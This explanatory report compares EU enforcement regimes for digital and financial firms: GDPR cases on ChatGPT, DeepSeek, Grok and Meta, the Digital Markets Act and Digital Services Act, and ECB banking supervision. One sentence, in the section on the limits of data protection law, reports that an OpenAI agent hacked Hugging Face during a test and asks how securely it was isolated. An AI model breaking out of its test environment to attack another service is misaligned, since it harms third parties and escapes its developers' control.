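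The law professor Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga dispute this in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), arguing that the court took the case away from Italy without showing how Ireland could decide it. A lead authority gets its power from the firm's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no Irish establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The clearest example is OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities of the breach within the required 72 hours, because that deadline passed a day before its Irish subsidiary existed. If Christakis and Monga are right, no authority in the EU can now penalise that failure.

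The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried. Its *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the Irish authority will deal with the alleged infringements, since the court did not rule on any of them. The EDPB's texts do not settle whether the court's reading is right. The 2019 opinion refers to "any" pending proceedings, which supports that reading. But a footnote in the task force's report says that proceedings on continuing infringements should be transferred, which is close to the distinction Italy drew.

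The judgment is also only a first-instance ruling by a single judge. As of June 2026, the Italian authority could still appeal to the supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Christakis and Monga would like the Court of Justice of the European Union to decide the point.

Courts can overturn national fines on other grounds too. A few days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled the 746 million euro fine on Amazon. It largely upheld the findings of violations but ruled that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

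### DeepSeek and other developers without an EU base

Like OpenAI at the start of 2023, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority. At the start of 2025 its chatbot gained millions of downloads within days, and Italy barred the two companies that run it from processing Italian users' data, according to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). The ban was still in force in March 2026.

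The two Italian bans had different results because OpenAI cooperated and returned to the market with a changed product, while DeepSeek did not engage with the GDPR's requirements and stayed out. A national ban puts pressure on a developer only to the extent that the developer wants users in that country.

A dozen European authorities have been investigating DeepSeek in parallel, and they may reach different conclusions about the same service. Christakis and Monga argue that if DeepSeek opened an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one of these authorities was due to issue a fine, all of them would have to give up their cases under the Rome court's reasoning.

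The rule therefore gives developers a reason to delay opening an EU office. A developer could launch without one, accept some emergency measures, and open an office when fines are imminent. The court did not find that OpenAI had planned this, and a company with millions of European customers has ordinary reasons to open an office there.

Italy has continued to act alone against smaller developers. In July 2026 its data protection authority fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, 158,000 euros. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the authority found weaknesses in how the company informed users and protected minors, and the company had been late in appointing the EU representative that the GDPR requires of many firms without an establishment in the EU. The authority had earlier fined the developer of a virtual companion 5 million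 euros, partly because its age checks did not keep out minors.

The Italian authority's response to sexualised deepfakes illustrates how much it matters where a company is established. It temporarily restricted data processing by the British Virgin Islands company behind Clothoff, an app that creates fake nude images. It warned users of Grok and ChatGPT, whose operators have a lead authority in Ireland, that they could be breaking the law, and reminded the providers to build data protection into their products. The one-stop-shop probably explains much of this difference, though Clothoff also exists specifically to make the kind of images that worried the authority.

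### Ireland as lead authority for Grok and Meta

Ireland's data protection authority was already the lead authority for X and Meta when they began training AI models on Europeans' posts. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok. No lead authority had used such powers against AI training before. X agreed to stop the processing permanently, and the proceedings ended in September without a ruling on whether the processing had been legal.

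In 2025 the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok. The inquiry covers whether the processing was lawful and transparent and whether X used the posts only for the purposes it had collected them for, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). A second inquiry, on the sexualised images, followed in February 2026. The Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X had a legal basis for processing the data of the people depicted, whether it built data protection into Grok's design and whether it assessed the risks in advance. The authority had been in contact with X for several weeks by then, but its announcement did not order X to stop anything. The same authority had gone to court over training data in 2024, so in principle it had a faster route.

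With Meta, the authority relied on negotiation. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Before resuming training in May 2025, Meta improved its notices, made it easier for people to object, and added technical safeguards, such as removing identifying details from the data and filtering the model's output.

Two German bodies challenged the revised plan. The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, and Hamburg's data protection authority began an urgency procedure. The court rejected the application on 23 May 2025, finding in summary proceedings that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests. Hamburg dropped its procedure soon afterwards.

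The Irish authority required changes from Meta, and from LinkedIn in a similar case, but unlike the German court, it has neither approved the companies' processing nor found it compliant, according to McCann FitzGerald. It could still penalise them later. Meanwhile, training goes ahead without the companies or their users knowing whether it is lawful, and a model is much harder to correct after training than before.

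A lead authority can also get involved before a product launches. Before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Agent feature in the EU in July 2025, the Irish authority reviewed the company's assessment of the data protection risks, asked for a technical demonstration and secured clearer information for users. This was a small intervention compared with Italy's 2023 ban, but it came before the launch, and OpenAI did not have to repeat the process with every national authority.

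### The EDPB's attempt at one reading of the law

During Meta's pause, the Irish authority asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB adopted its answer, Opinion 28/2024, in December 2024 after a 14-week procedure. According to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (2025), this led to "a harmonised European standard".

One question was whether a trained model still contains personal data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, whatever data it was trained on. The EDPB answered that not every model trained on personal data can be assumed to be anonymous. An authority has to consider whether someone could realistically identify people from the model or extract data it has memorised.

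The opinion also covers the legal basis for training. Developers can hardly ask everyone who appears in a large collection of web pages for consent, so they prefer to rely on "legitimate interest". This basis lets a company process data without consent if it has a lawful purpose and needs the data to achieve it, and if the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its interest. The EDPB did not rule out this basis for AI training, as Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) explains. But developers must show that the processing is strictly necessary and that less intrusive means would not work, and document their safeguards.

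The opinion gives all authorities the same tests but leaves each to apply them to particular models. Two authorities can agree that the risk of extraction matters and still disagree about how high it is. They can also disagree about how much an objection form helps someone who does not know that a developer has used their data. When a firm has a lead authority, the one-stop-shop can settle such disagreements in a binding decision. A firm like DeepSeek has no lead authority to write the draft decision that starts this process.

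The authorities may also agree less than they appear to. PPC Land cites a March 2026 analysis of 19 guidelines and regulatory actions, which found deep disagreement about the legal basis for training. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that legitimate interest can be a basis for certain AI-related processing. This would strengthen developers' case for relying on it, but authorities would still have to judge individual cases.

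### Speed, uneven results and the limits of data protection law

The best argument for national supervision from these cases is that Italy's data protection authority could act without anyone else's permission. In spring 2023 it obtained changes to ChatGPT while most other European authorities were still opening inquiries.

A lead authority can act quickly. Ireland's data protection authority got Meta and X to pause AI training within months of each other in 2024, but it has not issued a final decision on whether either company's training was lawful. It could intervene before ruling because a firm can agree to change its practice without admitting that it broke the law. Such agreements protect people sooner, but they give other developers little guidance about what is legal.

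The results also depended on where people lived, although the same law applies in all 27 member states. Italians temporarily lost access to ChatGPT in 2023 and have been subject to the DeepSeek ban since 2025. Financier Worldwide attributes the uneven enforcement on AI to differences in resources, technical expertise and national priorities, and counts Italy's authority among the most active. People elsewhere benefited when OpenAI changed its product in response to Italy, but they got no similar benefit from Italy's action against DeepSeek.

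Data protection law covers the use of posts for training, false statements about named people and fake images of them, and these cases dealt with all three. It applies much less to a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities or help someone build a weapon. After OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a data protection authority could have asked whether the attack exposed personal data and whether anyone reported it in time. Its remit would mostly not have extended to whether OpenAI should have run the test or how securely it had isolated the agent.

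## The Digital Markets Act: the European Commission as sole enforcer

A central authority for the largest data protection cases is still a proposal, but the EU has had one for digital competition since May 2023, when the Digital Markets Act (DMA) began to apply. The DMA covers a handful of platform companies, called gatekeepers because other businesses can hardly reach customers without them. Under ordinary competition law, an authority must prove after the event that a dominant company abused its position. The DMA instead lists in advance what gatekeepers must and must not do. For example, they may not rank their own services above rivals' services, and they need a user's consent to combine personal data from different services.

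Only the European Commission can designate gatekeepers, find violations and impose fines under the Digital Markets Act, so a company cannot get a more lenient enforcer by putting its European headquarters in a different country.

### From designation to a fine

The Commission presumes that a company should be designated a gatekeeper if it had an EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last year. The company must also run a "core platform service", such as a search engine, an app store or a social network, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A company that meets these thresholds must notify the Commission.

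When a company notifies the Commission that a service meets the Act's size thresholds, it can also argue that the numbers overstate the service's importance. Google and Microsoft succeeded with this argument for Gmail and Outlook.com, because email runs on open standards and neither service was an important gateway between businesses and customers. The Commission had received 15 such rebuttals by April 2026, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). It accepted seven outright, rejected three and opened further investigations into the other five.

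The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of the thresholds, after a market investigation. It did so in April 2024 with iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, and in November 2025 it began investigating the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. This route could matter for AI, since a chatbot that first reached 45 million users in 2025 could not pass the numerical test until 2028. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation therefore wanted to shorten the three-year period. The Commission kept the period unchanged, pointing out that it can also impose a limited set of duties on a company that is about to become a gatekeeper, though it has not yet used that power.

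A new gatekeeper has six months to comply. It then has to appoint a head of compliance, report every year on how it complies and publish a summary of each report. The Commission holds public workshops where competitors and consumer groups can question the companies. It also runs a channel for whistleblowers, which had received 152 submissions by spring 2026. Most enforcement consists of negotiation, which the Commission calls "regulatory dialogue".

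If it is unclear what compliance requires technically, the Commission can issue a specification decision, a binding list of measures for one company. In doing so it neither finds a violation nor imposes a fine, and the DMA gives it six months to finish. The first two such proceedings, both on Apple, began on 19 September 2024 and ended on the deadline, 19 March 2025. One of the decisions requires Apple to open nine iPhone features to other makers' smartwatches, headphones and similar devices. Apple has challenged both decisions in court. In January 2026 the Commission opened two more proceedings, on Google, about giving rival AI services access to Android and sharing search data with competitors.

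Non-compliance proceedings are the adversarial route, in which the Commission opens a case, sends requests for information and sets out its objections in preliminary findings. The company can see the main documents and reply, and its outside lawyers can read the whole file in a data room. Before deciding, the Commission consults a committee of national representatives. Under the DMA, the Commission should aim to decide within 12 months of opening the case, but nothing happens if it takes longer.

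The fine can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat violation. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

A gatekeeper can challenge any of these decisions at the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law only. WhatsApp needed more than four years to establish that it could challenge an EDPB decision before the EU courts, a question that doesn't arise under the DMA. But the review is slow. On 8 July 2026, 34 months after Apple was designated a gatekeeper, the General Court rejected its argument that its app stores for different devices were separate services, as Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports. Apple had to comply in the meantime, because a lawsuit does not suspend a gatekeeper's duties.

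### What national authorities and courts can still do

National competition authorities may investigate a suspected DMA violation on their own territory if their national law allows it, and report their findings to the Commission. They have to stop if the Commission opens its own case. They also lend staff to the Commission, as the Belgian, Dutch and Italian authorities did for DMA investigations in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

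National authorities can still use their powers under competition and consumer law against the companies the Act covers, and their cases can lead to changes across the EU. In April 2025 Germany's authority closed a case on the licensing of Google's maps and car software after Google promised changes. Italy's authority obtained promises from Google about how it asks users for consent, and Google extended them to the whole EU after Italian and Commission officials had worked together on the matter.

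Courts are the larger exception to the Commission's role as sole enforcer. A business or user can sue a gatekeeper in any member state for breaking the DMA, and the Commission knew of almost ten such proceedings by spring 2026. In August 2025 a court in Mainz ordered Google to stop requiring people to use Gmail when they set up an Android phone. The Cologne court that refused to stop Meta's AI training in May 2025 also considered the DMA and found no immediate breach, according to CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). The Commission was discussing with gatekeepers how the DMA's rule on combining personal data applies to training AI models.

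Google has warned that parallel lawsuits could undermine the DMA's uniform rules. National judges can read the same provision differently, though they can consult the Commission and refer questions to the Court of Justice. But an injured competitor can sue without waiting for the Commission to act.

### The record since 2023

The Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers in September 2023, and Booking in May 2024. By April 2026 it supervised 23 core platform services run by these seven companies. It had removed one service, Facebook Marketplace, from the list after Meta excluded business users from it.

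The European Commission had also opened seven non-compliance proceedings, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). It opened five on the same day, less than three weeks after the first gatekeepers had to comply.

| Subject of the case | Opened | Outcome | Months to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: choice of browser and default apps | March 2024 | Closed after changes, April 2025 | 13 |
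| Apple: telling app users about cheaper offers elsewhere | March 2024 | 500 million euro fine, April 2025 | 13 |
| Meta: "consent or pay" | March 2024 | 200 million euro fine, April 2025 | 13 |
| Google: own services in search results | March 2024 | Fine, July 2026 | 28 |
| Google: restrictions on developers in the Play Store | March 2024 | Fine, July 2026 | 28 |
| Apple: conditions for rival app stores | June 2024 | Preliminary findings, April 2025; open in April 2026 | – |
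| Google: demotion of news publishers' pages in search | November 2025 | Open in April 2026 | – |

The Commission fined Apple for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store, and Meta for the "consent or pay" choice it introduced on Facebook and Instagram in late 2023. It decided that users who refuse to let Meta combine their data must get an equivalent service that uses less of it. Both companies asked the General Court in July 2025 to annul the decisions, and the cases were still pending when the Commission reported on them in spring 2026.

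The fines did not end either case. Meta had added an option with less personalised advertising while its case was open, and it discussed that option with the Commission after the decision. It presented users with a revised choice in January 2026, nine months after the decision, and the Commission still has to find out how well it works. Apple was also changing its terms, and a year after the decision the Commission was still assessing whether the new terms complied.

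Google's first two fines under the DMA, imposed on 23 July 2026, totalled 890 million euros, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*. Google replied that its search results let people book travel directly without paying an intermediary, and that removing them had cost hotels and other businesses bookings. It also said the Play Store requirements would create a way around its security checks on apps. The company had 60 days to comply, reports Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*. Further fines looked unlikely because the regulators were pleased with its progress, according to The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026).

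These fines are small compared with the legal maximum. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover is more than 9 billion euros, so the 10% maximum would be more than 30 billion, and Google paid less than a thirtieth of that. Members of the European Parliament called the earlier fines "relatively modest" in a draft resolution of April 2026, and doubted that they would deter anyone.

### The Google Search case, month by month

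According to the European Commission's decision on Google Search, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), Google had to comply with the Act from 7 March 2024 and submitted its first compliance report that day. The Commission opened proceedings on 25 March, suspecting that Google gave its own services, such as flight and hotel search, better positions and more attractive displays than competing services.

The Commission sent Google four requests for information between May and August 2024. Google answered the first in five instalments, the last arriving 15 weeks after the request. Its last response to the four requests arrived on 9 September, five and a half months into the case.

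In its second compliance report, on 6 March 2025, Google maintained that it already complied and had changed nothing since the first. The Commission issued its preliminary findings on 19 March, just under 12 months after opening the case. By the target date for a final decision, it had only just told Google formally what it objected to.

The decision took another 16 months, during which Google proposed changes to its search pages and the Commission held workshops where hotels, airlines, comparison sites and others could comment on them. The Commission decided on 23 July 2026, after 28 months in total, more than twice the target.

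Some of the delay was probably justified. The case covered shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games, and a remedy that suits a comparison site can harm a hotel that wants direct bookings. But Google's competitors faced the disputed rankings throughout, and the Commission had finished its main requests to Google in the first six months.

### Is compliance real?

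The Commission concluded in its April 2026 review that the DMA is "fit for purpose" and needs no amendment. But it was judging a law it enforces itself, after only two years, so the review's supporting figures deserve more attention than its conclusion.

The clearest change concerns consent. At some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users now refuse to let the company combine their data, and the refusal rate reaches 90% on some consent screens. The choice mattered to those users, but the design of the screen affects the answer, so a refusal rate doesn't show on its own that the choice was fair.

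Phones have also become more open. iPhone users in the EU can install app stores other than Apple's, including the Epic Games Store and AltStore, and new phones show a list of browsers to choose from. The browser company Aloha reported a 250% rise in new users, and Mozilla said daily use of Firefox on iPhones had doubled in Germany and France. Both companies benefit from the browser rule, and a small browser can double its users while taking few from Apple or Google.

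Gatekeepers have made uneven progress on interoperability, the ability of other companies' products to work with their systems. Apple received 102 interoperability requests between May and December 2025 and had released solutions in response to 22 requests, according to its compliance report for 2026. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released no solutions in response. Some requests may be unreasonable or technically difficult, but it is very unlikely that all 57 are.

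Some respondents to the consultation accused gatekeepers of "formalistic" compliance, meaning that a company does what the text requires but in a way that keeps people from using the rights it gives them. The Commission made a similar allegation in its open case against Apple over rival app stores. In its preliminary view, Apple required developers to accept terms that included a new fee, set overly strict conditions of entry, and made installation burdensome and confusing for users.

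Gatekeepers reply that the rules are expensive, vague and sometimes bad for security. Their complaint about vagueness is less convincing because they have the right to ask for a specification decision, and none had done so by April 2026.

The DMA has given people new options, and many people use them. There is much less evidence on whether gatekeepers have lost market power or prices have fallen, and the Commission still plans to develop a framework for measuring such effects.

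The review leaves open how the DMA will apply to AI. The DMA covers a gatekeeper's AI features when they are part of a designated service, such as Google Search. A separate chatbot would need its own designation, perhaps as a "virtual assistant", though no company has yet notified a service in that category. For now the Commission intends to enforce the existing duties rather than widen the law's scope, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* points out.

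### The Digital Services Act: a division by size

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other risks on online platforms and divides supervision by the size of the service. The Commission supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise the smaller ones.

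Only the Commission can enforce the additional duties of the largest platforms, such as assessing and reducing the risks they pose to society. For duties that apply to smaller platforms too, the coordinator in a large platform's home country may also act, as long as the Commission has not opened a case on the same matter.

The Commission's own 2020 proposal left even the largest platforms mainly to national coordinators, with the Commission stepping in when it suspected a violation. The governments of the member states changed that in 2021. Verfassungsblog's *Independence as a Desideratum* (2025) suggests that they may have wanted a supervisor strong enough to face the largest companies, and may also have wanted to avoid the capture of national authorities that critics saw in GDPR enforcement. If so, the experience with Ireland's data protection authority helped persuade national governments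 to give up power voluntarily, which they seldom do.

The Commission opened its first formal DSA case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company 120 million euros two years later. It objected that X's blue tick misled users, because anyone could buy a mark that once showed an account was verified. It also objected that X gave the public too little information about advertising and gave researchers too little access to data. The fine covered these more straightforward parts of the case, but did not settle whether X did enough against illegal content and disinformation, which the Commission had also been investigating since December 2023.

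The Commission began investigating Grok in January 2026, within weeks of the wave of sexualised images. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before building the chatbot's functions into the platform. The Commission could open one case for the whole EU without first settling which country was in charge. It had this power because X is a very large platform, not because Grok is an AI model. If the same chatbot had been offered only as a separate app, it would have been unclear whether the DSA covered it.

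Some DSA cases bring quicker results. After Romania annulled its presidential election over suspected manipulation on TikTok, and the Commission opened an investigation, TikTok improved its labelling of political content and assigned 120 more experts to combat manipulation. CFG attributes these changes partly to public anger. It also cites a NATO-affiliated study of Polish and Lithuanian Facebook accounts that found no overall decline in harmful content after the DSA took effect. A central supervisor can get a platform to act on a prominent problem without much change in the platform's everyday conduct.

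### What a single enforcer solved and what it did not

Authorities examined Meta's "consent or pay" model under several laws, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Under the DMA, the Commission reached a decision for all 27 countries in 13 months, and no national authority could object to it or wait for another to act. Meanwhile, Ireland's data protection authority was investigating the model under the GDPR, and a network of national consumer authorities was examining how Meta presented it to users. Central enforcement removed the conflict between countries, but the DMA still overlapped with other laws. The Commission and the EDPB are now writing joint guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR apply together.

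The Google Search case took 28 months, compared with 32 for the WhatsApp case, which went through the one-stop-shop and a dispute between authorities. The Commission set out its objections in 12 months, half the time Ireland needed, but then took 16 months to reach a decision, twice as long as in the WhatsApp case. Two cases prove little, especially as they concerned quite different conduct, but disagreement between national authorities cannot explain the 16 months, because those authorities had no vote.

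The Apple and Meta decisions show that the Commission can come close to its target. Critics in the European Parliament blame the longer cases on a shortage of staff and fear of American trade retaliation, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act*. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition, denied giving in to pressure and said that decisions have to be sound enough to survive in court. Her argument has some force, since a Luxembourg court annulled the Amazon fine for faulty reasoning, but it does not explain why the DMA should have no binding deadline. Several respondents to the consultation asked for one, but the Commission saw no reason to change the rules. The EU has now set a numerical deadline for nearly every step under the GDPR.

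A single enforcer also decides what not to investigate. Of the 19 enforcement actions under the DSA that CFG counted between May and autumn 2025, most concerned protecting minors, including four cases against pornography sites. That priority is defensible, but a national authority that thought election manipulation was more urgent could not have opened its own case on a large platform's systemic risks. Under the DMA, member states can ask the Commission for certain market investigations but cannot make it open one. They have no equivalent of the GDPR's urgency procedure, which Norway used against Meta when it thought Ireland was acting too slowly.

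Inaction is also harder to detect when only one authority can act. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) notes that it is difficult to prove the Commission should have opened a case, because often only the parties have the relevant information. Under the GDPR, outsiders could judge the Irish authority's work against the objections other authorities raised to its draft decisions. A company's competitors can still take a DMA case to a national court, as the Mainz ruling on Gmail shows, but they must pay for it themselves and gather evidence without the Commission's investigative powers.

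## Banking supervision by the ECB: central decisions and joint teams

The Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) combines elements of the DMA and the one-stop-shop. The ECB makes decisions about the euro area's largest banks for every country at once, much as the European Commission does for gatekeepers. But national supervisors do much of the work on each bank and hold most of the seats on the board that approves the decisions.

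Unlike the authorities that pursued Meta and Google, bank supervisors also monitor each bank all year instead of waiting for a complaint or a suspected violation. They can demand changes because a bank is taking too much risk, even if it has broken no rule.

### Why governments gave up national control

Before November 2014, each euro-area country supervised its own banks. National supervisors met in EU committees, but these could only exchange information and issue non-binding guidance. The banking crises in Ireland and Spain showed that bank failures in one country could endanger the whole currency. *The Single Supervisory Mechanism* (Angeloni, 2016) describes a loop in which governments had to rescue their banks, which damaged public finances. Weak public finances then reduced confidence in the banks, because they held so much of their own government's debt.

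The decision was also part of a bargain over bank rescues. In June 2012 euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, could put capital directly into troubled banks once a single supervisor existed. Countries that might have to pay for other countries' banks did not want to leave those banks to the supervisors who had overseen them before the crisis. The EU adopted the SSM Regulation in October 2013, and the ECB took over supervision on 4 November 2014.

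### Which banks the ECB supervises

The ECB directly supervises banks that are classed as significant, which means they meet at least one of several criteria. The simplest is having total assets of more than 30 billion euros. A smaller bank can qualify if its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP, if it does a lot of business across borders, or if it has requested or received aid from the European Stability Mechanism. The three largest banks in each country normally count as significant too, so the ECB supervises some banks even in the smallest member states.

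At the start of 2023 the ECB directly supervised 111 banks, which held 82% of banking assets in the participating countries, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023). Under ECB oversight, national authorities supervise the less significant banks, which numbered about 3,500 in late 2015.

The ECB still has some power over smaller banks. It alone grants and withdraws banking licences, whatever the bank's size. It can also take over direct supervision of any smaller bank if it considers this necessary to apply high standards consistently. In March 2019 it took over supervision of PNB Banka at the request of the Latvian authority, and in August it declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The EDPB, by contrast, cannot take over a data protection case, even when the lead authority produces no draft.

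### The L-Bank ruling

L-Bank, the development bank of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, did not want the ECB as its supervisor. It had more than 30 billion euros in assets but considered itself very low-risk. The SSM Regulation allows the ECB to leave a large bank with its national authority in "particular circumstances". L-Bank argued that this exception applied because German supervision was good enough.

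The ECB refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in May 2017. The court held that the exception applies only if national supervision would achieve the regulation's aims better than supervision by the ECB. L-Bank had argued only that German supervision would achieve them equally well. The Court of Justice confirmed the judgment in May 2019.

In the L-Bank case, the General Court held that the ECB has exclusive competence for the supervisory tasks in the regulation, for small banks as well as large ones. National authorities carry out some of these tasks for smaller banks, but as part of a system for which the ECB is responsible. On this view, the German authority that supervises a local savings bank is helping the ECB to exercise a European power.

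Germany's Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the arrangement differently in July 2019. It found the SSM compatible with the German constitution, partly because national authorities had kept their own powers over smaller banks. The two interpretations rarely lead to different results in daily supervision, since the ECB can take over a smaller bank under either one, but the difference would matter if a national authority refused to hand over a bank.

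The ruling distinguishes between who holds a power and who does the work, whereas under the DMA the same body has both roles. The ECB has exclusive competence, but it can leave the supervision of thousands of banks to national authorities and intervene when it is dissatisfied with the result.

### Joint teams and the yearly review

Each significant banking group has its own joint supervisory team. A coordinator from the ECB leads it and may not be a national of the country where the bank has its headquarters. The authorities of the countries where the bank has a substantial presence appoint sub-coordinators, and the other members are supervisors from the ECB and those authorities.

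The make-up of a joint team depends on where the bank does business. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) gives the example of two German banks. One operates in Germany and the United States, so its team has one sub-coordinator, a German. The other operates in Germany and France, so its team has a German and a French sub-coordinator, and Germans make up a smaller share of the staff because French supervisors join them.

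The team for a small significant bank without foreign subsidiaries may have only a few members, while the team for a large international group can have well over 50, according to *Joint Supervisory Teams* (2018), an article published by BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, and written by a team member there. Larger teams form groups for particular risks, and everyone works in English with the same IT systems.

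A team's main regular task is a yearly review of its bank, called the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. Banks need capital, mostly money from shareholders and retained profits, to absorb losses. The law sets a minimum for all banks, and in the review the team works out how much more its bank needs.

It looks at four areas: the bank's business model, its governance and risk management, the risks to its capital, and the risks to its liquidity and funding, meaning its ability to pay its debts when they fall due. The bank's data produce a numerical score for each risk. The team can use its knowledge of the bank to adjust the score within limits, a principle Angeloni calls "constrained judgement". ECB specialists outside the team then compare the results across banks, which is meant to stop a lenient team from treating its bank more favourably than similar banks.

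In its decision after each annual review, the ECB can raise a bank's capital requirement and order the bank to correct particular weaknesses. After the first common review, in 2015, bank-specific requirements rose by 0.3 percentage points on average. The ECB can therefore increase or reduce the pressure on a bank every year without proving a violation. The GDPR and the DMA give regulators no such graded tool.

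### From a draft to a decision

When a joint team wants to impose a requirement on a bank, it drafts a decision and consults all the authorities represented on the team. The bank can normally comment. The draft then goes to the Supervisory Board, which has a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and one representative of each national authority. The board usually decides by simple majority, so no country has a veto.

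The Supervisory Board cannot take the final decision, because the EU treaties reserve that for the ECB's Governing Council, where the central bank governors sit. Legislators therefore created a "non-objection procedure", in which the Governing Council adopts the Board's draft by not objecting to it, normally within two weeks and faster in an emergency. If the Council objects, a mediation panel with one member per country tries to resolve the difference. A bank can ask an internal review board of outside experts to re-examine a decision, and can also sue in the EU courts.

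An authority that disagrees with a draft can therefore argue its case within the team and again on the Board, but the Board's vote settles the matter. In the WhatsApp case, eight months passed between Ireland's draft and its final decision because the authorities had to go through a separate dispute procedure.

The ECB's procedure is still cumbersome. According to a 2018 BaFin publication, the path to a final decision had "become much longer" than under national supervision, because so many authorities had to be consulted and two bodies had to approve the result. Most of the ECB's supervisory decisions concern whether bank managers are suitable for their posts. In 2017, assessing a board member took 164 days on average. The ECB then let its senior managers take the simpler decisions, and by 2021 the average had fallen to 110 days, according to the European Commission.

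Large banks use internal models to calculate their own risks, and they need the ECB's permission to introduce or substantially change one. These approvals have been a bottleneck, because the ECB was short of specialists and some banks announced just before an examination that their model wasn't ready, when it was too late to reassign the examiners. While it waits for approval, a bank may go on using a model that underestimates its risks.

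### What the ECB found in 2014

Before it took over banking supervision, the ECB examined 130 banking groups, which made up about 85% of the euro area's banking sector. This comprehensive assessment combined a review of the loans and other assets on the banks' books at the end of 2013 with a stress test, which calculated how much capital each bank would have left after an economic downturn. National supervisors and the banks did much of the work, and ECB teams checked it.

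The review reduced the value of the banks' assets by 47.5 billion euros, according to *The next SSM term*, a study for the European Parliament (Götz, Tröger and Wahrenburg, 2019). The review also added 136 billion euros, or 18%, to the banks' non-performing exposures, which are mainly loans that borrowers have stopped repaying or probably won't repay in full. With the stress test included, 25 banks were short of capital by a total of 24.6 billion euros. Several had already raised the money by the time the ECB published the results, which left 13 banks with 9.5 billion euros still to raise.

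The 18% increase is the most informative of these figures. The loans had not changed, but the ECB applied one definition of a bad loan in all countries, and some national supervisors had evidently accepted a looser one. This is good evidence that national supervision had been inconsistent, but weaker evidence of how well the ECB would supervise banks afterwards. The ECB had a reason to be strict in 2014, because people would blame national supervisors for losses it uncovered before November and the ECB for losses that came to light later.

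### Comparing banks under the ECB with banks under national supervision

Banks' finances improved after 2014, but not all of the improvement was due to ECB supervision. New EU capital rules began to apply that year, the euro area was recovering from its debt crisis, and interest rates fell below zero. Economists have therefore compared banks that moved to ECB supervision with banks that stayed under national supervision, since these changes affected both groups.

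Haselmann and colleagues did this with German data. A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, and its capital must be at least a set percentage of the total. Large banks calculate the weights with their own models, so a lenient supervisor can let a bank report low weights and hold less capital.

Many German firms borrow from several banks. If a firm owes money both to a bank that moved to the ECB and to one that did not, the two banks should judge its chance of defaulting about equally. Haselmann and colleagues used Germany's credit register for 2008 to 2017 to check whether they did. They looked at all 43 German banks that used internal models, of which 29 had moved to the ECB, and estimated

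$$y_{ijt} = \alpha_{ij} + \alpha_{jt} + \delta\,(\text{Post}_t \times \text{SSM}_i) + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

where $y_{ijt}$ is the risk weight that bank $i$ reports for its loan to firm $j$ in quarter $t$. The term $\alpha_{ij}$ takes out anything permanent about that bank's relationship with that firm, and $\alpha_{jt}$ takes out anything that happens to the firm in that quarter, such as the loss of a big customer. $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after the ECB took over, and $\text{SSM}_i$ is 1 for banks that moved. So $\delta$ is the additional change at those banks, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is whatever remains unexplained.

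Risk weights rose by about 7 percentage points as a result. Losses on the loans did not change, so the loans had probably not become riskier. Before the ECB took over, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for the same firm, although their losses on such loans were higher. This difference disappeared under the ECB. German supervisors had in effect treated large banks more leniently than small ones. They had not been more lenient with banks that had heavy losses, which makes it less likely that they were trying to protect weak banks to help the local economy.

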